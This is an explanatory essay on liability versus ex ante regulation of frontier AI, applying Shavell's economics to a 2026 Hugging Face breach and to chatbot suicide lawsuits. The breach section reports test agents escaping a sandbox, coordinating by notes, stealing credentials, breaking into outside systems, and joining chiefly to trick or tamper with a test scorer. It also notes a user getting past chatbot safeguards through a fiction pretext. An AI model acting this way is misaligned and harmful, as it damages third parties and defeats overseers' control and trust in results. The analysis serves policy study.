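# Separate rules for frontier AI development and ordinary AI deployment

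## Unpaid harm to outsiders and the two ways of regulating AI

Laws can regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) models or their use. Development rules mainly cover frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. Rules on use cover deployers, the employers, banks, hospitals and public bodies that use AI systems, usually built on another company's model. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,200 AI bills that US state legislators introduced in 2025. Almost 150 became law, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI.

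Some lawyers, economists and legislators want a separate regime for frontier development because they think building the most capable models exposes outsiders to catastrophic risks without compensation. They think ordinary uses can stay under general technology law, which applies whether or not AI is involved and includes negligence, consumer protection, computer-misuse law and the rules of each sector. Others would regulate only uses, and some want to regulate both development and uses.

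Ex ante regulation imposes duties, such as tests, disclosures, audits or licences, before any harm occurs. Liability applies after harm occurs, when a court orders whoever caused it to pay for it. The prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful.

### From training to everyday use

A frontier model begins as a training run. The developer buys or rents specialised chips, gathers a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts that data well. Chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers have some influence over the process, but the developer decides how large the model will be, what goes into it and which safeguards it gets. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside experts, then test the model for dangerous capabilities. Testers often give it tools, such as the ability to run code, so it can cause harm outside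 the company before it has any customers. It can also do so when employees use it internally to write software or do research. A law written for hiring or lending would not apply at these stages, because no outside business is using the model yet.

How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps. If it offers the model through a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the developer's computers), it keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut a customer off. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and remove the safeguards. Downstream developers then adapt the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data). The deployer chooses the task, whom the system will affect, and whether a person checks the output.

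Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for rules aimed at developers. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. Several contributors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which such rules would bind.

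Curl and Rozenshtein point out that earlier interventions are blunter, since restricting a general-purpose model limits its good uses along with its bad ones. They advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. An employer cannot find out whether the model behind its hiring software could help someone design a pathogen, and the developer cannot foresee how one employer among thousands will rank its applicants. By this reasoning, the law should place duties on developers to address the pathogen risk and on employers to address harm from how they rank applicants. A law for developers must still define its scope, which statutes usually do by training compute or cost.

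### Why a contract leaves the bystander out

An externality is a cost that a person or organisation imposes on others and does not pay. In these disputes, third parties bear that cost, meaning people or organisations that an AI system harms even though they did not choose to use it and have no contract covering it.

Suppose a drug company pays a developer for access to a model. If the model gives wrong answers, the drug company loses money, so it will pay less for an unreliable model or insist on a warranty. That gives the developer a reason to improve it. Now suppose the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. The drug company bears no more of that risk than anybody else, so it has little reason to pay extra for a safer version. The two companies can agree on which of them will cover a lawsuit, but that only decides who pays. Bystanders would have to take part in the negotiation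 for the price to reflect the risk to them, but there are millions of them, and none knows in advance that he or she will be a victim.

Training and deploying frontier AI models creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

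A model that speeds up medical research or makes legal advice cheaper also helps many people who never pay its developer. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit may build too little, which is a reason against heavy rules. Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes, and that letting developers avoid paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy. His reply is convincing where a developer can reduce the risk without losing much of the benefit, but less so where the only effective precaution is to hold a model back, because the subsidy would then have to make up for benefits that nobody has yet seen.

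### Shavell's four factors

Under negligence liability, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability, which in US law mixes elements of both, makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. The choice of rule also affects how much of a risky activity goes on. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding whether to go ahead with the activity.

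In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that whether a society should rely on liability or safety regulation depends on four factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each method costs to administer.

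Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. In Shavell's companion paper of 1983, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a regulator that cannot observe each firm's circumstances has to set one standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. This favours liability, but liability depends on what the injurer believes about the risk, and a developer's beliefs may be wrong if dangerous capabilities can surprise it. Shavell extends his model to this case and finds that when firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, liability falls further short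 of inducing enough care. A regulator that received test results from every developer might understand some dangers better than any one of them, which is an argument for reporting duties.

Hiring software presents a different knowledge problem. The employer knows the job, the vendor knows the program, and officials have decades of experience with discrimination law, yet they still struggle to define a fair program mathematically. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that many of them are incompatible with one another.

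The two cases differ most in whether the party responsible could pay for the harm. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it could owe. A frontier developer may be among the richest companies in the world and still be unable to pay for the harm from a pandemic. A rejected applicant's claim is for lost pay and perhaps distress, which most employers of any size can meet. The difference is enormous but still one of degree, because a small software vendor might not survive the claims of a hundred thousand applicants at once.

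Some people harmed by AI may be unable to sue, or may not find it worthwhile. Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to its source than climate damage, where nobody can connect a particular storm to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. This is plausible where the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps records, but doubtful where an unknown person uses published weights. Weil himself describes a harm for which no suit could succeed: one company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, another developer rushes out a release in response, and the rushed release hurts people. Suing over the hiring tool is also difficult, because a rejected applicant often has no idea that a program ranked her, or how it ranked anyone else, and her loss may not justify a lawyer's fee.

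Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to write and enforce rules whether or not one happens. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the US National Academy of Engineering, favours lawsuits for events of very low probability. On its own, that argument would support liability for AI catastrophes. But there are few frontier developers, and supervising them costs much less than inspecting every employer that buys hiring software.

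Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Frontier development resembles those hazards mainly because no developer could pay for the worst outcome. Hiring software differs from ordinary accidents mainly because so few applicants would sue. The four factors therefore don't support regulating only developers and leaving everyone else to liability. Shavell's reasoning also supports a duty to tell applicants about the software, which would be an ex ante rule for an ordinary use of AI.

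In Shavell's model, a rule and liability usually work best together. The rule sets a minimum level of care, and liability induces the riskier firms to exceed it. But if the injurer's assets are very small compared with the harm, or a suit is very unlikely, the threat of damages leads no firm to exceed the minimum, and liability adds nothing to the rule.

### A $1 trillion harm and a $50 billion developer

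The injurer's decision in that model fits on one line. It chooses its spending on care, *x*, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the injurer's assets. An injurer who is held liable pays min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the harm and the assets, because nobody can pay more than they have. Society is better served if the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*. The two sums are equal when the victims are certain to sue and the assets cover the harm.

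A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in assets and a model that carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. Strict liability applies, and the victims would certainly sue. The expected harm is $1 billion. A $200 million precaution would halve the risk, reducing expected harm by $500 million for a net gain to society of $300 million. But the developer cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so its expected damages are $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it. The precaution would therefore cost the developer $200 million and save it $25 million.

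Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, because a careful injurer escapes liability entirely under negligence but only becomes less likely to face it under strict liability. If courts count the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that takes it saves the whole $50 million, which is still only a quarter of what the precaution costs. The precaution would begin to pay for itself at $200 billion in assets under negligence and at $400 billion under strict liability. Shavell's example was an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He argued that the gap between the utility's assets and the possible losses distorts both how safely it runs the plant and whether it builds the plant at all.

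The developer in this example cares only about its own money. Real managers also worry about their reputations, prosecution and their own lives, and a $1 trillion catastrophe might well harm them too. These concerns may be enough to make them take the precaution, even though the threat of damages is not.

A rule that requires the precaution avoids the problem, as long as the penalty comes before the harm and costs the developer more than $200 million, or the authorities can stop the model from running. To write a good rule, officials need to know that the precaution exists, how well it works, what it costs and roughly how bad the harm would be, and they need to be able to check compliance. If the precaution turned out to cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the rule would cost $200 million to prevent $100 million in expected harm. Even under a well-chosen rule, the developer doesn't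 pay for the remaining $500 million of expected harm, so it has no reason to look for a better precaution or to ask whether the model is worth building.

Full insurance would also change the developer's calculation. At a price equal to the expected loss, $1 trillion of cover costs $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. If the insurer can verify the precaution, it will charge the lower premium, and the developer will spend $200 million to save $500 million. But no such developer would buy the policy voluntarily, because 95 percent of the premium would cover losses that it would never have to pay. The authorities would have to make insurance compulsory. To do that, they would need to know how large the harm could be, while the insurer would estimate its probability. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, the premium is the same with or without them, and cover makes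 the developer less careful, as Shavell also found.

No single insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss under such a policy, and even the insurance pools that serve nuclear power cover far smaller sums. A law could instead exclude firms whose assets are worth less than the harm. Such minimum asset requirements address the problem that parties with too little to lose engage in harmful activities too often and take too little care (Shavell, 2005). But with these numbers, the requirement would shut out every developer worth less than $1 trillion, whatever good its models might do.

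A tax equal to the expected harm avoids the problem of limited assets, since the developer pays a small certain sum instead of an enormous uncertain one. A company with $50 billion could afford the $1 billion it would owe without the precaution, and the precaution would be worth taking because it would cut the tax to $500 million. The authorities need not know what the precaution costs, but they must know the size of the harm and its probability both with and without the precaution. A flat tax, which would be the same in either case, would affect only the decision to build the model. Weil thinks that a tax suits carbon dioxide, since the contribution of each tonne is fairly clear, but would be hard to set for AI because it is harder to tell how much any one decision by a developer contributes.

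### Deterring harm and paying for it

The example concerns only deterrence, which means preventing harm through incentives. Compensating victims for their losses is a separate aim. Liability serves both aims when the defendant can pay. A fine deters harm but gives victims nothing, while a public relief fund pays victims without making anyone more careful. In the example, a rule that halved the risk would not compensate the victims of the catastrophes that still happened. A lawsuit would give them the developer's entire $50 billion, or five cents for each dollar lost.

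Courts often reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money, without injury or property damage. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by the charterers, who had lost the use of the ship but did not own it. Judges fear that one accident would otherwise lead to endless claims, as losses spread from each business to its suppliers and customers. Economists add that one shop's lost sales are often another's gain, so total private losses can overstate the loss to society. If an attacker used an AI model to shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops might lose sales and have no negligence claim against anyone. The developer could then expect to pay even less in damages than its assets would allow. A rejected job applicant's loss is also purely financial. This is one reason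 applicants rely on discrimination statutes, which do allow claims for lost pay.

Compensation fails in an extreme catastrophe. Money cannot make up for the loss to the dead, and their heirs may be dead too. Weil writes that an award becomes unenforceable if it bankrupts the company that owes it or if the disaster is so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions. Any pressure on the developer has to come before such an event, whether from a regulator, an insurer or, as Weil proposes, a court deciding a smaller case.

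## The Hugging Face breach and harm done during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task with little human direction. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released and did not intend to release, so there was no outside deployer to whom a law on AI use could apply.

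Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents got in with other users' credentials, and the terms of its account are very unlikely to have put a price on the risk of its tests going wrong.

### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment intended to keep agents away from the open internet. For the test, OpenAI also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to find out the most a model could do.

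In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble to May. Agents in training runs could not reach files they needed, so they began leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network. By May 26 some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed agents using the notes and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and the next day investigators found signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI shut the store down, blocked the routes it had found, told JFrog, which makes the software, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

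Agents regained internet access on July 8 and collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, gain administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face confirmed access to five customer datasets, the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP reports in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The company found no sign that the intruders had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

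Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It went to law enforcement and announced the breach on July 16, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another internal alarm led OpenAI staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the next day the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

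### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems, work on its premises for a total of six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the tests, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

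The investigators also read the agents' written reasoning. The most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents had already found a way to cheat and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or access and credentials to share. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem gave a similar explanation, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

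OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the work to how the agents behaved, excluding the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the intrusion and the adequacy of OpenAI's own inquiry. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped validate its key findings. The account is credible to the extent that it embarrasses OpenAI, but nobody outside has published a check on what it leaves out. METR has since called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents at AI companies, according to The Decoder.

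### Hugging Face asks for computing power

On July 28, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done, instead of suing. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build cyber defences. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, much less than a full release to researchers at large. OpenAI did admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives cyber defenders special access to its models.

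Much of the benefit of the $100 million would have gone to others besides Delangue's company, and he did not present the sum as an estimate of its losses, so it would not have been compensation in the usual sense. He treated the breach as a problem for the whole industry and said he saw no malice on OpenAI's part.

His choice is relevant to Shavell's point that liability deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to sue, since it had detailed logs and technical staff and OpenAI had admitted its part, but it still preferred a public appeal. This may be because it does business with OpenAI and works in the same small industry.

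### The suit without damages

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit whose computers the agents had not entered, filed the first lawsuit over the breach on September 29. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST seeks an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It does not ask for damages, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

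LASST brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over an unlawful business practice that cost them money or property. Courts can award them an injunction or restitution, but not damages. LASST says it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the spending was not just preparation for a lawsuit.

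LASST also argues that "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions is itself an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That comes close to asking a judge to treat an externality as a legal wrong. If the argument succeeded, general business law could apply to frontier development without a new statute. But applying it would be hard in practice, as the wording of the proposed order shows. Part of the order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" entering computers without permission, and OpenAI says it didn't know what its agents were doing. The rest would forbid unlawful or unfair practices in general, which gives engineers little idea of what to change.

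OpenAI cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. A developer can still raise other defences, including that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else shares the blame, such as the users who left their credentials exposed. The statute therefore does not impose strict liability, and a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

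### California and Florida go to court

State officials also used general law. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, as MLex reported in *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, part of the coalition, wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI had not released it, and the error suggests how readily people assume that a model must be released before it can hurt anyone.

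California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. His office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

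Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he named would together owe $3.5 million. Counting each person who saw a misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger sum. But civil penalties would go to public funds, and restitution would do little for Hugging Face, which lost staff time and security but paid OpenAI nothing.

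Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further on September 28, when he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Uthmeier requested it in a lawsuit he had filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the breach, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. He argues that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

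His request combines a rule on use with a rule on development in an ordinary consumer-protection case. EPIC, a US privacy group, welcomed the original suit as proof that "No law has an AI exemption". But a judge who granted the order would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail, who may provide it and when it is good enough. That would be a licensing system for a single company, and it would not apply to rivals. OpenAI has said it prefers industry-wide policies.

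No court appears to have ruled on the requests from LASST, California or Florida by December 2026. The latest coverage of Florida's request, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times, October 27), mentions no decision. On November 12, several non-profits went further and asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at OpenAI and four other companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

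### Other models that reached outside systems

Bonta's complaint also shows how little outsiders knew. According to SGGP, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. The cases are self-reported, and many may have harmed nobody outside the company. One involved access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. LASST lists that case along with a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Both came to light only after the July breach.

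Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30, more than a week after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though not all of them involved an outside victim.

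None of these developers appears to have paid anyone for the harm. Hugging Face is also unusual because it discovered the intrusion and told the public before the developer did. A smaller company with poorer logs might have learned of a break-in months later from the developer, or never. Weil expects AI harms to be fairly easy to trace, and the Hugging Face case supports him, since the two companies' records matched within hours once they compared them. But harm can be traced only if someone looks for it, which is an argument for requiring incidents to be reported, as the European Union already requires of the developers of its highest-risk models.

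### Whether rules on deployment would have helped

Even legally required safety checks before release might have missed the breach, because the agents were running in a different setup from the one customers would have used. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If OpenAI's own measurement is roughly right, inspectors of the finished product would have seen a much safer system than the one in the laboratory.

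The safeguards on released products even hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to process the malicious code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

A statute could stretch the idea of deployment to cover this case, because OpenAI put its agents to use, if only on a test. Treating a developer as the deployer of any agent it runs internally would close the gap without separate rules for training models.

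The breach also gives only partial support to laws that identify frontier developers by computing power or cost. The danger came from running agents that were good at hacking, with safeguards off, where they could reach the internet. A security contractor could do the same by adapting an open model that someone else had trained. A rule for dangerous tests, whoever runs them, would fit this harm better than a rule for large training runs, although for now the most capable agents tend to appear first inside frontier companies.

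### The case for ordinary law

Jacobs reported that some security researchers blamed the breach on human error in a badly isolated test environment. On this view, OpenAI showed a familiar kind of corporate carelessness that the law on hacking and negligence already covers.

The evidence for carelessness is strong. Many workloads shared one set of credentials, the staff on call let a suspicious test continue, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding the administrator-level break-in. Yet the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, including some in software made by JFrog, and shared what they found. Correct settings alone would not have removed those flaws. More capable agents make every ordinary mistake more dangerous because they can find and exploit it within hours. Negligence law can account for this because it requires more care as the danger grows.

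Computer-misuse law fits the case less well. California's statute applies to people who access a computer "knowingly" and without permission, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. Legislators wrote both with human intruders in mind. LASST alleges that the agents knew what they were doing, and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew too or were wilfully blind. The warnings show that staff knew agents had escaped before, but not that anybody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Assembly Bill 316 doesn't settle the question of knowledge, because it bars the autonomy defence without treating an agent's knowledge as the company's.

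If a court found the necessary knowledge, Hugging Face would have a good claim of its own. The California statute lets the owner of a computer recover its losses, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. Without that finding, Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence, and courts are wary of awarding negligence damages for purely financial losses. The federal act would not help with a negligence claim, because it rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

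OpenAI could easily afford to compensate Hugging Face, so the breach is not an example of a judgment-proof developer. General law lacked a way to act between the first warnings and the attack. Bonta's subpoena came in October. A duty to report serious escapes might have alerted officials sooner, but only with a very short deadline. OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in on July 5. With a week to report it, the company could have waited until July 12, a day after its agents began taking data from Hugging Face. A duty to stop testing after such a discovery until someone independent had checked the repairs would have applied before the restart on July 7.

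## The chatbot death lawsuits and product liability

The Hugging Face breach came from a model that had no customers, whereas the lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots concern finished products with millions of users. The families sued under laws that don't mention AI. Most of the people who died were users who had accepted the company's terms, so they were not third parties in the way Hugging Face was. But customers can put little pressure on a company when they are children whose parents don't know what the product does.

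### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play invented characters or imitate celebrities, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a character in *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her complaint alleges that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. It also alleges that the company neither told his parents nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

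She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. A family can lose on negligence and still win on product liability, or the reverse, because negligence depends on whether the company took proper care and product liability depends on whether the product was defective.

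The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. She did dismiss the emotional distress claim, which Futurism noted is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

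American courts have long hesitated to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who fell gravely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. Conway made a similar distinction in Garcia's case, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. A claim about a missing age check clearly concerns the app. A claim about a design that leads a character to declare its love for a child is harder to classify, because the alleged defect consists largely of words.

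Garcia's lawyers described the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product (Tech Justice Law Project, *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!*, 2025). Conway referred more narrowly to the app. That difference would matter to a developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center. The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. Even if a higher court sided with the critics, a claim about a missing age check might survive, because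 it isn't about any particular message.

### Google as a supplier

Garcia argued that Google, which did not run the app, was liable as the maker of a component, much as a company that supplies brakes can be liable for a car crash. Under Florida law, the supplier of a part can be liable if the part was defective or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the finished product. Garcia alleged that Google had helped develop the technology behind Character.AI, and Conway let the product claims against Google go ahead.

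This part of the case was most relevant to developers that supply models to other businesses. The theory depends on the supplier's close involvement in the finished product. A company that only rents out sound, general-purpose computers would be hard to sue on this basis. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of firms without helping any of them design an app might be hard to sue too. The claimant would then have to show that the model itself was defective.

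Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle Garcia's case and those of families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. No court therefore decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or whether Garcia's allegations against Google were true. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal an order like Conway's immediately, and the settlement ended any prospect that an appeals court would review it in this case. Other judges are free to disagree with it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a significant shift in judicial thinking, but one trial judge's preliminary ruling is limited evidence of that. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give claimants false hope.

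Secret settlement terms also weaken deterrence, because a company deciding how much to spend on protecting children cannot find out how much Character.AI and Google paid over Setzer's death.

### Proving defect, causation and damage

A product can be defective because one unit came out wrong, because the design is unsafe, or because the maker failed to warn about a danger. Most chatbot suits allege unsafe design and inadequate warnings. To judge a design, many courts ask whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the first test, a family might argue that the app could have verified ages, or ended a conversation about suicide and alerted a parent. An expert would then have to show that the change was practical and would probably have helped.

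A defect is harder to prove in a chatbot than in a ladder. The same message can produce different replies on different days, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues. The victim's family needs the company's records to learn which version the victim used and what the company's engineers knew. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, calls proof of a defect a "significant hurdle" for people suing under product liability.

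Some alleged defects are features the company chose deliberately. In her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) complained of a memory function that builds a psychiatric profile of children. A claimant can challenge a feature like that by comparing the product with a version that lacks it, without having to explain how the model generates each sentence.

The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defect and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke this link, with some exceptions. Saved conversations help the family because they record what the chatbot wrote and when, evidence that is rarely available for a conversation between two people, but they cannot show what the victim would have done without the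 app.

Damage is the easiest element to prove after a death, when relatives can claim for lost financial support and companionship. It is harder to prove when a user survives with a worsened mental illness, because doctors may disagree about how much of it the chatbot caused. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI on October 16 that include both kinds of claim. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and others involve harm to mental health.

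### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT was defective and that the company had failed to warn parents of known dangers.

They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued, according to Eliza Orlins, a public defender and sharp critic of the company (*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*). If that is right, it is relevant to whether the product was defective as well as to what OpenAI knew. A system that could detect the danger could presumably have stopped the conversation or called in a person, which would be a feasible safer design.

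OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death and blamed his "misuse" and unforeseeable use of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI's terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth. The company also said that Raine was under 18 and lacked parental consent, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story.

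The terms are probably the weakest part of this defence. Minors can usually withdraw from contracts, and US courts generally don't let a manufacturer use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuring a consumer. Misuse is usually a full defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, so the rule against seeking advice on self-harm may hurt OpenAI because it suggests that the company foresaw such requests.

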